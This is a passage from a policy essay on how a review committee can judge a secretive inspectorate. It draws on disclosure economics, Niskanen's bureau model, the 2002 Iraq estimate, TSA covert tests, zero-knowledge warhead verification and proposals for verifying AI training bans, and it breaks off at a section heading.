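If the inspectorate were free to publish its log, the committee could learn a lot even from a refusal to publish it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains why with the example of a box of apples. Buyers can see that the box holds up to 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If he says nothing, a buyer should assume that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", a buyer should assume that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". A seller who expects buyers to reason this way does best to disclose the exact number.

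Economists call this process unravelling. Milgrom (1981) proved a similar result in *Good News and Bad News* for a salesman who can report or conceal each of several pieces of data about a product. In equilibrium, the buyer suspects that anything the salesman withholds is unfavourable.

An inspectorate that wants to be renewed has a reason to publish its log if the log records many attempts to break the prohibition. If it could publish the log without any drawback and chose not to, the committee deciding on renewal should conclude that the log was nearly empty.

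The argument depends on the strong assumptions that the seller knows the facts, buyers know that he knows them, disclosure costs almost nothing, and somebody can check his claims. Milgrom points out that the buyer in his model can also verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know", but the committee could not verify such a statement about a secret log.

Classification also gives the inspectorate an innocent reason to say nothing. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied a similar problem in business, where managers withhold news even though releasing it would not affect their firm's future earnings. In one of his explanations, managers can hide news because investors cannot tell them from managers who have none. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, show that this is mathematically the same as a disclosure cost that is randomly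 either zero or infinite and that only the manager can see. A law against publication works like an infinite cost.

Another invented example gives an idea of how much shelter this provides. Score the inspectorate's evidence from 0 (no threat) to 100 (an extreme threat), with every score equally likely. Let $q$ be the probability that the law forbids publication, whatever the score. When the inspectorate is free to publish, it does so only if its score is at least as high as the average score the committee would infer from silence. Call that cut-off $t$. A formula that Bertomeu and colleagues take from earlier work then gives

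$$q(50 - t) = (1 - q)\frac{t^2}{200}.$$

If the law never forbids publication, $q$ and the cut-off are both 0, and Grossman's result holds again. If there is an even chance that the law forbids it, the cut-off is about 41, so an inspectorate with a score of 10 can keep quiet and a rational committee will treat its evidence as if it scored 41. Even if the chance is only one in ten, an inspectorate with any score below 24 gains by keeping quiet.

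The inspectorate is in a better position than Dye's managers, because its own officials may have classified the log. The committee should therefore ask who has the power to release each piece of evidence. If a foreign government supplied it under originator control, the inspectorate's silence means very little. If the head of the inspectorate could declassify a yearly total now but refuses, the committee has some reason to be suspicious, although even a total might expose an informant.

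Partial disclosure can be worse than silence. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few items, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable ones. An inspectorate allowed to declassify three cases would likewise choose the three most frightening. The Stanford Graduate School of Business, describing research by Anne Beyer and Dye, calls such a disclosure a half-truth, one that is accurate in itself but misleading given what the speaker has withheld.

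Milgrom's buyer allows for selective disclosure, but real audiences seem to do so only in part. Zhou and Zhou (2020), in *The Dog that Did Not Bark*, studied companies that gave investors no guidance about future earnings. These companies' shares returned 0.41 percentage points less than expected around the next earnings announcement, which suggests that investors had not fully treated the silence as bad news. Legislators have less money at stake and fewer chances to learn from their mistakes, so they may well do worse.

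### Niskanen's monopoly bureau

Everything so far assumes that the inspectorate wants to survive. *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (Niskanen, 1968) gives an economic reason to expect this. William Niskanen, who worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon, assumed that the head of a government bureau tries to maximise its budget. Salary, reputation and power tend to grow with the budget, as does the ability to do good, so the assumption covers public-spirited officials too.

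In Niskanen's model, a bureau acts like a monopolist making a take-it-or-leave-it offer. It offers the legislature a whole programme for a whole budget, rather than selling its services one at a time. It can therefore expand until the programme's total cost equals its total value to the public. With Niskanen's illustrative demand and cost figures, a competitive industry would produce 100 units and leave consumers with a substantial gain. The bureau would produce about 167 units and leave consumers no better off than if it did not exist.

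The legislature can't easily detect this, because the bureau has no reason to reveal its lowest possible costs, or even to find them. Niskanen also expected bureaus to spend much effort promoting demand for their work, for instance by presenting it as a public "need" to meet regardless of cost. Because the public gains so little in his model, he thought pressure to continue a bureau would come mainly from the bureau and its suppliers. If he is right, a sunset committee should not take their energetic support for renewal as evidence that the country needs the agency.

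Niskanen wrote mainly about costs and output. His argument applies more strongly to an agency that enforces a ban, because that agency controls the information about its costs and output and also supplies the evidence on how much of its work the public needs.

The weak point of Niskanen's model is its passive legislature. Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, object that this legislature reveals the most it would pay and lets the bureau choose, although real legislatures make the final decision on budgets. When they add a legislative committee that bargains with the bureau, the outcome depends largely on how the committee conducts its oversight, and overspending is no longer inevitable. Conybeare, in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*, adds that Niskanen's result holds only if the bureau can extract the full value of every unit it supplies.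 Niskanen later allowed for motives other than a larger budget.

These are good objections to the claim that bureaus always grow too large. They do less to answer the worry about information, since a committee that bargains hard over an inspectorate's budget still depends on others for information about the danger. Niskanen recognised that the legislators who supervise a bureau often value its work more than their colleagues do. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had full access and wanted more reactors, is a good example.

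### The October 2002 estimate on Iraq

American intelligence on Iraq before the 2003 invasion is a rare case where a secret threat assessment can be compared with the version officials gave the public. In 1991 the UN Security Council had banned Iraq from holding or developing chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. Inspectors enforced the ban until they left in 1998.

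In September 2002, with a vote on war with Iraq approaching, senators on the Intelligence Committee asked the director of central intelligence, George Tenet, for a National Intelligence Estimate, the most authoritative assessment that the American intelligence agencies produce together. The agencies finished it in a few weeks. Officials had begun a public paper in May at the request of the president's National Security Council, and they merged that draft with declassified parts of the estimate to produce the CIA paper *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002). The White House released excerpts from the classified estimate in July 2003, four months after the invasion began. The Parliament of Australia's *Appendix F* reprints them.

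| Subject | Classified estimate | Public paper |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in the evidence | Analysts lacked specific information on many key aspects | Absent from the key judgments; the main text mentions gaps and attributes them to Iraqi concealment |
| Chemical stocks | "Little specific information", but probably at least 100 metric tons and possibly 500 | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
| Nuclear programme | Most agencies thought Iraq had restarted it; the State Department's intelligence bureau found the evidence inadequate | "Most analysts" thought Iraq was restarting it |
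| Drones | Probably meant to deliver biological weapons; Air Force intelligence thought reconnaissance more likely | "Most analysts" thought they were probably meant to deliver biological weapons |
| Delivery of biological weapons | By bombs, missiles, aerial sprayers and covert operatives | The same list, with the words "potentially against the U.S. homeland" added |
| Terrorist attacks on the United States | Iraq appeared to be holding back for now | Not mentioned |

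The Senate Intelligence Committee published its findings in July 2004. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, the committee concluded that removing the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgements to a public that couldn't see the original. It also objected to the omission of the Air Force footnote, because the Air Force was mainly responsible for technical analysis of drones. A careful reader could infer from the words "most analysts" that someone disagreed, but not that the dissent came from the specialists.

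Officials told the committee's staff that they had removed phrases such as "we assess" for style, because the paper was supposed to represent the whole government. That may explain the missing pronouns, but not why the admission about chemical stocks was left out. Neither Tenet nor the official who had overseen the estimate could tell the staff who had added the reference to the American homeland.

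Senator Jay Rockefeller, the committee's vice chairman, said that the changes "broke all in one direction", towards greater danger. This is nearly right, but the public paper was slightly more cautious on two points. It added "probably" to the list of chemical agents Iraq was making, and it said Iraq could build a bomb with foreign nuclear material "within a year", while the classified text gave a range of several months to a year. Neither difference would have changed the mind of anyone deciding whether to support a war.

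The public paper exaggerated the classified estimate, which was itself too confident, so a reader with a clearance would have been better informed but still wrong about the main point. The estimate expressed high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, but searchers found no stockpiles of them after the invasion. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr 2004) reports the committee's finding that the estimate's main judgements either overstated the underlying intelligence or were not supported by it.

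The estimate was also hard to correct because of how analysts treated missing evidence. They had high confidence that they were failing to detect parts of the weapons programmes, and they attributed this to Iraqi deception. This is like assuming that the chemical inspectorate's log would be empty about as often with a live threat as without one, in which case an empty log would give no evidence about whether a threat exists.

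Outsiders had little chance to catch any of this in time. As late as June 2004, the CIA answered a request for the estimate with a copy that had text on only 14 of its 93 pages, according to the National Security Archive (2004), a group that seeks the release of government records. Almost all of that text had been public for a year.

The case supports the part of Niskanen's argument about control of information better than the part about budgets. The government controlled the evidence, and the public version left out many of the reasons for doubt. It is much less clear that a bureau was trying to enlarge its budget, since the White House had asked for the public paper and the administration was making a case for war. The Heritage Foundation read the Senate report as offering no evidence that political influence shaped the analysis. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures*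 (2004), the shift between earlier assessments and the October estimate suggested undue influence from policymakers but did not prove it. Either way, a committee that looked only for budget motives would have missed the problem.

### The case for keeping assessments secret

Defenders of secrecy can fairly reply that informants die when governments publish what they have reported, and that violators could learn from a detailed log which suppliers and routes the inspectors watch. These risks justify withholding a lot of evidence, but rarely how confident analysts are or the fact that a specialist agency disagrees. The phrase "little specific information" could hardly have exposed a source. The White House later released the dissents and the list of confidence levels, although by then the war had made some of the material less sensitive.

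Cases are harder when explaining the doubt would expose a source, for instance because only one person supplied the information. The public then has to rely on someone else to check the assessment, as Americans did when a board with security clearances examined official claims about telephone surveillance. But the agency can still publish its confidence level without giving the reason for it.

Secret warnings also sometimes prove right. In late 2021 American and British officials warned that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. Many people doubted them, partly because the 2002 warnings about Iraq had been wrong, but Russia invaded in February 2022. Suspicion of Iraq had also been justified in the 1990s. For four years after the Gulf War, Iraqi officials claimed to have done only small-scale, defensive biological research. In 1995 they admitted producing biological agents and putting them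 into weapons, after inspectors confronted them with evidence that Iraq had bought large quantities of material for growing bacteria, and after the former head of its military industries defected. It would have been a serious mistake to infer innocence from the earlier lack of proof, and this may be part of why analysts overcorrected in 2002.

Such cases show that a committee shouldn't dismiss a warning just because the evidence is secret, but not how often secret warnings are right. To judge that, the committee would need a list of all the inspectorate's past warnings, with dates and outcomes, because the inspectorate would prefer to discuss its successes. Old warnings are usually less sensitive than current ones, so this list is one of the easier things to demand. Even a complete list can mislead, because a warning that prevents the event it predicts looks like a false alarm.

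### Whether rival assessors would help

In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), Niskanen proposed competing bureaus and private firms as alternatives to the monopoly bureau. He thought that a bureau facing strong competition would be fairly efficient, and he complained that reformers kept merging bureaus that did similar work. For a sunset review, competition would mean having a second body assess the threat from the chemical.

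In the Iraq estimate, the dissenters were right more often than the majority, at least on the questions they disputed. Energy Department experts thought that the aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy were poorly suited to enriching uranium. The State Department's intelligence bureau accepted their view and judged that the tubes were most likely for artillery rockets. It also called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious". Searches after the war found no revived nuclear weapons programme. Competition between agencies had produced the right doubts, but the public paper included only some of them. It mentioned that some specialists thought the tubes were probably for conventional weapons, but it didn't name the agencies that disagreed or include the State Department's view that the evidence for a revived nuclear programme was inadequate.

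But the agencies' rivalry did not stop them from wrongly concluding that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The published key judgements record no dissent on this point. The agencies shared much of the same reporting, and they remembered having underestimated Iraq before 1991.

Agreement among assessors is stronger evidence when their reports are independent. Suppose, in another invented example, that an assessor has a 0.8 probability of reporting a live threat if there is one and a 0.3 probability if there isn't. Starting from even odds, one such report raises the probability of a live threat to 73 percent, and three independent reports raise it to 95 percent. If all three assessors repeat the same informant, the probability stays at 73 percent. Counting agencies can also mislead because agencies may reach the same conclusion while disagreeing about the evidence. The Energy Department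 agreed with the majority that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme but rejected the tubes as evidence, though most agencies considered them compelling.

Competition can also lead agencies to exaggerate a threat. If two agencies both receive larger budgets when the threat looks worse, each has a reason to make its assessment more alarming than the other's. Critics from outside government do not necessarily prevent this. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside critics, known as Team B, challenge its estimates of Soviet forces, and the panel produced a more alarming picture, much of which later proved exaggerated. Miller and Moe think that competition between bureaus in general is not necessarily better than a monopoly, because so much depends on what the legislature does.

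A second assessment is still worth paying for if the rival team gains nothing from renewal and can publish its disagreements and confidence levels without the inspectorate's approval. The team would also need the raw log, including the entries that staff rejected and every past definition of an attempt. If it had only the inspectorate's summary, it would tend to repeat the first team's mistakes, and the committee might mistake the two teams' agreement for confirmation.

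## Secret inspection methods

Even if a rival team confirmed that the chemical was still dangerous, the committee would have to decide whether the inspectorate can catch people who break the ban. An inspection method is any technique an enforcer uses to choose targets, detect violations or confirm compliance. Inspectorates often keep their methods secret for reasons that have little to do with protecting intelligence about the danger.

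### What an inspectorate can hide

| What the inspectorate hides | Who would gain from disclosure | What a reviewer loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Targets: the sites it will visit next | Violators at those sites, who could clean up first | Any check on whether inspectors avoid powerful firms |
| Selection rule: how it picks sites | Violators who can change whatever the rule looks for | A way to estimate how many violators inspectors miss |
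| Instruments and their detection limits | Violators who could stay just below the limit | A way to judge how much a clean inspection proves |
| Informants | Violators who want to silence or punish them | A check on whether tips come from reliable people or from business rivals |
| Results | Violators, if the results show weak enforcement; honest firms and the public in any case | The most direct evidence on whether enforcement works |
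| The inspected party's own secrets | Competitors and foreign governments | A way to check the inspectors' reasoning about a particular site |

Some of these secrets need to be kept much longer than others. A list of targets loses most of its value to violators on the day of the visit, so the inspectorate could publish it afterwards. An informant's identity may need protection for life. An instrument's detection limit stays sensitive while inspectors use the instrument, but they could publish the limit after retiring it.

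Whether the inspectorate can disclose a secret also depends on who owns it. The inspectorate could publish its own results, but a firm's production process belongs to the firm, which may have let inspectors in only because they promised not to reveal it.

### Whether a published method still works

The case for secrecy is that violators adapt to inspection methods they know about. If the inspectorate announced that its air samplers could not detect leaks under a gram, a careful manufacturer would keep its leaks below that amount.

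The linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs dealt with a similar problem in military codes in 1883. He held that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, which users can easily change. An inspectorate that followed this principle would publish the design of its inspection system and hide only something small and replaceable, such as the result of a random draw. The principle offers little help with informants, because an inspectorate can't replace them each week as it would a key.

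Suppose there are 100 chemical sites, five of them in violation, and the inspectorate visits 20 chosen at random. Assume for now that inspectors always recognise a violation when they visit. The chance that they miss all five violators is

$$\frac{80}{100}\times\frac{79}{99}\times\frac{78}{98}\times\frac{77}{97}\times\frac{76}{96}\approx 0.32.$$

Suppose five of 100 sites are breaking a ban, and each year inspectors visit 20 sites chosen at random. They have about a 68 percent chance of catching at least one violator in the first year. If the same five sites keep breaking the ban, the chance rises to 97 percent over three years. Publishing the selection rule doesn't change these odds, as long as nobody learns early which sites were chosen and violators can't hide the evidence once they hear that inspectors are coming.

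Detection still depends on the inspectors' instruments. If inspectors recognise only half the violations they visit, the chance of catching at least one in a year falls from 68 to 41 percent. Publishing the rule can also weaken deterrence. A firm that reads it learns that the chance of a visit each year is one in five. If the firm had expected a higher chance, it may now decide that the profit from a violation is worth the risk.

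Random sampling is useful to the review committee mainly because it allows an estimate of how many violators inspectors miss. The committee needs that estimate to tell whether inspectors are finding fewer violators because there are fewer or because inspections are failing. If inspectors visit a random fifth of sites each year, they will visit a fifth of the violators on average, so the committee can multiply the number found by five and then correct for violations that inspectors fail to recognise. It should pool several years of results, because even with five violators, inspectors would find none in about a third of years.

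Suppose the inspectorate visits the 20 sites that buy the most of a certain solvent, and all five violators are among them. Inspectors catch all five while the rule stays secret, but if it leaks, all five can avoid inspection by splitting their orders among front companies. The inspectorate might not notice for years, because it could mistake a run of clean inspections for success.

Targeting can still be the better choice. If the solvent rule works perfectly until it leaks, it is more likely than random sampling to catch at least one violator as long as the chance of a leak is below 32 percent, and it catches more violators on average unless that chance exceeds 80 percent. Targeting also makes sense when violators can't easily change the feature the rule relies on, or when violations are very rare. With one violator among 10,000 sites, 20 random visits have a 0.2 percent chance of finding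 it, so inspectors would do better to follow a good tip.

The inspectorate can also combine the two. If it picks ten sites by the solvent rule and ten at random from the other 90, it keeps a 45 percent chance of catching someone even after the rule leaks. The random visits could also show that the rule had stopped working.

### The airport tests that leaked

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screens air passengers in the United States for weapons and explosives. In 2015 auditors for the inspector general of its parent, the Department of Homeland Security, posed as passengers and tried to carry banned items through checkpoints. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015), published by ABC News, reported that screeners had failed 67 of 70 tests. In one test, an auditor set off an alarm, and the screener who patted him down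 missed the fake explosive taped to his back.

Officials confirmed the figure to CNN, according to WTVR's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons* (2015). Fortune (2015) reported that the department reassigned TSA's acting head, Melvin Carraway. CFR's *How Not to Red Team* (2016) notes that the public was never supposed to learn the result.

The inspector general, John Roth, could tell senators much less in public. In his September testimony, *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration's Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings* (2015), he called the results "disappointing and troubling" but gave no failure rate. He thought TSA was justified in classifying the results, their analysis and the specific weaknesses as Secret. He did disclose that the tests had been run at eight airports, though the leaked account had described dozens, and that auditors without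 special knowledge or training had conducted them and found consistent results.

TSA already had an excuse for bad test results. In 2013 its head, John Pistole, called the testers "super terrorists" who knew exactly which weaknesses to exploit. Roth's description of the auditors who ran the 2015 tests weakened that excuse without revealing how to beat a checkpoint.

The leak's effect is harder to judge. An attacker could conclude from it that he would probably get through, but apart from the taped device, it revealed little about how. The department did not need the leak to start acting. Roth testified that the Secretary had ordered a plan within 24 hours of seeing preliminary results. But earlier confidential warnings had achieved less. In 2014 the inspector general had found no improvement in checked-baggage screening since 2009, despite an investment of over $550 million. TSA's own covert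 tests had also shown failures similar to those of 2015, according to Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*.

TSA had another set of covert test results, in which its screeners' reported pass rates for 2015 were probably too high. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in *Aviation Security* (2017) that TSA had hired an independent contractor to run the same tests as its local staff at the same airports, and had found that screeners did worse when the contractor ran them. Even a reviewer with full access would therefore have needed to know who ran the tests.

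GAO's public report omits the covert results because TSA classified them. It does report that an average of nearly 95 percent of screeners passed every part of their annual skills review on the first try. This figure and the leaked one can both be right, because the annual review tests particular skills and the auditors tested the whole checkpoint. But a reader who relied on official publications would have seen only the favorable figure.

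The inspector general still publishes little about such tests. The public summary of the 2017 round, DHS Office of Inspector General's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017), reports unspecified vulnerabilities in staff performance and equipment. An ABC source put the failure rate at around 80 percent, according to International Airport Review's *'Disturbing' TSA failures laid bare in undercover test*. That may be an improvement on 2015, but outsiders can't tell whether the two rounds were equally difficult. The inspector general also withheld the results from its 2022 summary on baggage, *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA's Checked Baggage Screening*.

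TSA set up a process in 2015 to fix the weaknesses its tests revealed. GAO found that this process had not resolved any of them by 2019, as quoted in Defense Daily's *GAO Finds Mixed Results In TSA's Covert Testing Efforts*.

A more recent dispute concerned whether TSA itself could use a secret report. In July 2025 Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, announced that passengers could keep their shoes on during screening. According to IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*, the inspector general completed a classified report in November that found many body scanners could not properly check shoes, and Noem reclassified the findings.

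AlterNet's *Ex-Trump chief caused 'serious vulnerabilities' to security with TSA report lies* quotes a letter in which the inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, asked her to lift limits on circulation so that his office could discuss corrections with TSA. Five months later the agency had not responded, according to internal messages described in CBS News' *A security warning, buried*. These accounts rely heavily on the inspector general's side, but if they are right, secrecy kept the evidence from the people who were supposed to fix the problem.

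### Air marshals and missing evidence

Sometimes an agency that keeps its methods secret has no good evidence that they work. The Federal Air Marshal Service, part of TSA, puts armed officers on selected flights, and cost about $800 million in fiscal 2015. Officials told GAO that deterring attacks was one of the marshals' main contributions, but TSA had no data on whether the marshals or its other measures deterred attacks. The service did track how well it met its targets for covering flights, but this measures how busy marshals are, not whether they prevent attacks.

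Deterrence is hard to measure because an attack that nobody attempts leaves no record. GAO's finding shows that an agency may lack good figures on it, even though a reviewer who is told that the details are secret may assume that somebody inside has them. An earlier GAO review, from 2016, found that even senior officials might have an inaccurate impression of the service's performance because it had not reported all its scores to them.

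GAO recommended that TSA look for ways to measure deterrence, and later closed the recommendation as implemented. From 2018 to 2021, TSA officials studied how attackers might change their plans in response to security measures, for instance when those measures became more visible or less predictable. GAO's public explanation, on its page for the 2017 report, describes these studies and how managers used them, but doesn't estimate how many attacks marshals deter. By August 2024 the service had carried out 17 of the 20 recommendations GAO had made since 2016, according to GAO's *Federal Air Marshal Service* (2024). This is progress in management, but it doesn't establish that the marshals are worth their cost.

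Outsiders have tried to answer that question without secret data. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, concludes from its writers' own cost-benefit studies that the service fails badly. They estimate that marshals can be on little more than 5 percent of flights, and argue that even 20 percent would not justify the expense. The average may understate the marshals' value, because the law directs them to high-risk flights. Outsiders can estimate overall coverage but can't tell how well the service chooses flights.

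GAO had more success with TSA's behaviour detection programme, in which officers watched passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception. TSA cited 178 sources to support its list of signs, but GAO found that 175 of them gave no valid evidence for the signs TSA had linked them to. Reviewers could judge this method largely from published research, without testing it in an airport. The department had rejected GAO's 2013 advice to limit funding, but it later cut 471 full-time posts from the programme.

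### What international inspectorates publish

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Under its standard agreement with countries that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, the agency must protect their commercial and industrial secrets. It may share what it learns only with its governing board and with staff who need the information, except that it may publish summaries of a country's nuclear material if the board and that country agree.

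The IAEA still publishes an annual statement of its conclusions for groups of countries and some of its technical goals. These goals include a threshold of 8 kilograms of plutonium, the amount at which the agency can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. Critics have argued that a skilled designer would need less. Outsiders can dispute the figure because the agency publishes it, but they can't see how well inspectors meet their goals at a particular plant.

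The Chemical Weapons Convention has an annex on confidentiality. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the treaty, grades sensitive information and restricts it to people who need it. Its staff sign secrecy agreements, and a special commission hears disputes over breaches. In an inspection demanded by another country, the host may remove sensitive papers and cover equipment unrelated to chemical weapons. The organisation publishes annual reports on its inspections, and in 2023 it announced that member countries had destroyed all their declared stockpiles.

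The convention also comes close to what Kerckhoffs recommended, because firms can read the rule for selecting plants without being able to predict which ones will be chosen. Its published text requires the organisation to choose ordinary chemical plants at random, weighted by factors such as geographical spread and the information it has about each plant.

These confidentiality rules keep a lot of detail from reviewers, but without the rules, governments and companies would be unlikely to admit inspectors. Member governments see more than the public does, so outsiders depend partly on those governments to notice poor work.

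### How to confirm a warhead without seeing its design

A country that agrees to dismantle nuclear warheads has to convince inspectors that the warheads aren't fakes, but it won't let them learn how they are designed. One older solution is an information barrier, an electronic system that measures the warhead and shows only a green or red light. But the inspectors may suspect that the host has rigged the electronics, and the host may suspect that the inspectors have bugged them.

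*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes never recording the sensitive measurement. It adapts the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing why.

*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, a 2012 paper, explains the protocol with marbles. Alice wants to show Bob that two bags hold equal numbers of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, choosing a random number for each pair and putting that many marbles in both buckets. Bob counts the marbles in nine pairs of his choice, and if the buckets in each pair match, he can be fairly confident that the tenth pair matches too. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair. If Bob counts equal totals, the bags held equal numbers,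 but he can't work out how many marbles were in each bag.

For warheads, neutrons replace the marbles. The detectors contain tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike them, and they have no electronics to rig or bug. A 2013 article, *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, sets out the procedure:

1. The parties randomly select a warhead at a deployment site to serve as the reference. They seal it and the warheads awaiting dismantlement in containers, and track them all to the test facility.
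2. They agree on the number of bubbles a detector would show if nothing stood in the neutron beam, say 1,000.
3. The inspector announces which way each container should face and where to put the detectors.
4. The host works out how many bubbles a real warhead would produce at each position, and secretly preloads each detector with the rest. If a real warhead would produce 300, the host preloads 700.
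5. The host offers the detectors in pairs. The inspector chooses which one of each pair to use on the reference and which on the warhead under test.
6. The host exposes both objects to the neutrons, and the inspector counts the bubbles.

If both objects are real, every detector shows about 1,000 bubbles, a total everyone knew beforehand, so it doesn't reveal the design. The random variation doesn't reveal it either, because the host includes the right amount of randomness in the preloads to make the totals vary by about 32 bubbles around 1,000 whatever the design.

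Suppose the host presents a fake that would produce 450 bubbles instead of 300. To hide this, the host preloads one detector with 550 for the fake and the other with 700 for the reference. If the inspector pairs them as the host hoped, both detectors show 1,000. If she swaps them, the fake's detector shows 1,150 and the reference's shows 850. The host has an even chance of escaping detection in one round, but only about a 3 percent chance over five. Glaser (2015) gives the inspector's confidence after five rounds as 95 percent.

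In the 2013 article, Glaser and colleagues simulated a test object in which the host had replaced the tungsten rings with lead. With 60 to 65 detectors, their best statistical test missed the substitution less than 1 percent of the time and wrongly flagged 5 percent of valid objects for retesting. Physicists later tried the method on aluminium and steel cubes. They clearly detected three of four altered arrangements, but the evidence was weaker for the fourth, in which they had swapped one steel cube for an aluminium one. These results are encouraging, though cubes are much simpler than a warhead.

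*Zero Knowledge Protocol*, by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, sets out several objections that researchers at Sandia National Laboratories raised. The method shows that objects match the reference, so a set of empty containers will pass if the reference is also an empty container. Inspectors therefore need other evidence that the reference is a real warhead and must keep track of it between inspections. A failed test can also reveal part of the design, even if a slightly misaligned detector caused the failure, and small errors could leak information over many tests.

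In cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier, Bob, but gives him nothing that would convince a third person, who might suspect that he and the prover, Alice, had staged it. This limitation matters for outside review of arms control, because other governments and the public may want to know that the inspector and the host are not colluding. An outsider can study the whole published procedure but, without an independent record of the inspector's random choices, can't be sure they were made honestly.

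### How far AI verification has come

Inspectors enforcing an AI ban would have to find out whether a data centre was training a forbidden model, preferably without seeing a company's code, data or finished models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes one approach, compute accounting. A data centre records what its chips have done, and inspectors check the record, for instance by repeating some of the work on computers that both sides trust. They then check whether the chip time left unaccounted for is too short for a forbidden training run.

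Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. Inspectors confirm lawful uses for 7 million, which leaves 200,000 unexplained. If a forbidden run needs a million, this data centre could not have done it alone in that time. But ten such data centres working together would have 2 million unexplained chip-hours, enough for two forbidden runs. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres for this reason.

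Other methods would reveal less about the work. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a proposal to send mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an unreported run, but the auditor learns nothing about what it is computing. Scher and Thiergart also favour limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group could still send out answers to users but could not exchange the much larger amounts of data that training across many groups requires. Even a company that knew all about this limit could not easily get round it, provided inspectors guarded the equipment.

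In 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the verification methods they surveyed needed years of research and development. Inspectors could already visit data centres, count chips and install cameras, if governments let them in. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features inside chips, two use external devices, and the other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies.

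Baker and colleagues think companies or governments could probably evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The methods that rely on people need less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government determined to cheat. As of October 2026, no one appears to have demonstrated a complete system. AI verification is therefore less mature than the warhead method, which physicists have tried on simple objects.

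Even perfect verification would answer only some of the questions in a sunset review. Baker and colleagues point out that if inspectors proved that a company had trained a model with fewer operations than the limit, reviewers would still need a separate analysis of whether the limit reduced the danger.

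## Review by people with security clearances

An inspectorate that can't publish its catch rate could show it to a few outsiders who promise to keep it secret. Governments usually answer the secrecy problem this way, and it would suit the committee reviewing the chemical ban, since violators wouldn't learn the rate. But the public can't check a cleared reviewer's evidence, so it has to judge the reviewer instead, by asking what files she saw, whether she could publish her conclusions, and who could have fired her for them.

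### Who may look, and who can fire them

| Reviewer in the United States | Access | Power to publish | Who can remove its members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence committees of Congress | Very wide by law, though the president may limit news of the most sensitive covert actions to eight leaders | Can vote to release a secret; if the president objects, the full chamber decides | Party leaders and the chamber, then voters |
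| Inspectors general | Nearly everything in their own department, though some department heads can stop an inquiry on security grounds | Public reports, minus whatever the department keeps classified | The president, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and reasons |
| Government Accountability Office | Broad by law, but intelligence agencies often resist | Public reports, minus whatever the agency keeps classified | Congress, by impeaching its head or passing a joint resolution for listed causes |
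| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | What government lawyers submit, sometimes with a cleared outside lawyer to argue against them | Judges write opinions, but the executive decides what to declassify | Congress, by impeachment; otherwise a judge's term on the court ends after at most seven years |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Classified records on counterterrorism across the government | Public reports, as far as classification allows | In dispute since the president removed members in 2025 |

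Surveillance court judges have more secure jobs than inspectors general but less direct access to information. They are federal district judges with life tenure who serve on the surveillance court for up to seven years, and they depend largely on what the government's lawyers tell them. Inspectors general can search their departments' files themselves, but President Trump dismissed about seventeen of them in January 2025 without the required notice. In September 2025, a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

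An inspector general also can't force an agency to act on advice. The Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI kept no complete record of requests to run especially sensitive searches of intercepted messages, and suggested tracking them in a spreadsheet. According to a letter Wyden (2026) sent to other members of Congress in April, the FBI refused because the spreadsheet would "require additional resources".

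Only the congressional committees have a formal way to publish a secret over the president's objection, and they hardly ever use it. The House committee first used its procedure in February 2018, to release a Republican memo about surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser, and the president did not object. Individual members can do much less. In March 2013 Senator Wyden, who knew from secret briefings that the National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting Americans' telephone records, publicly asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the agency collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir." Wyden knew this was wrong but could not correct it without revealing the programme. Wyden (2026) could still only urge other senators to read his classified letter about a court ruling in a secure office.

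Members may not want to object in the first place, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's alliance with its agency showed.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

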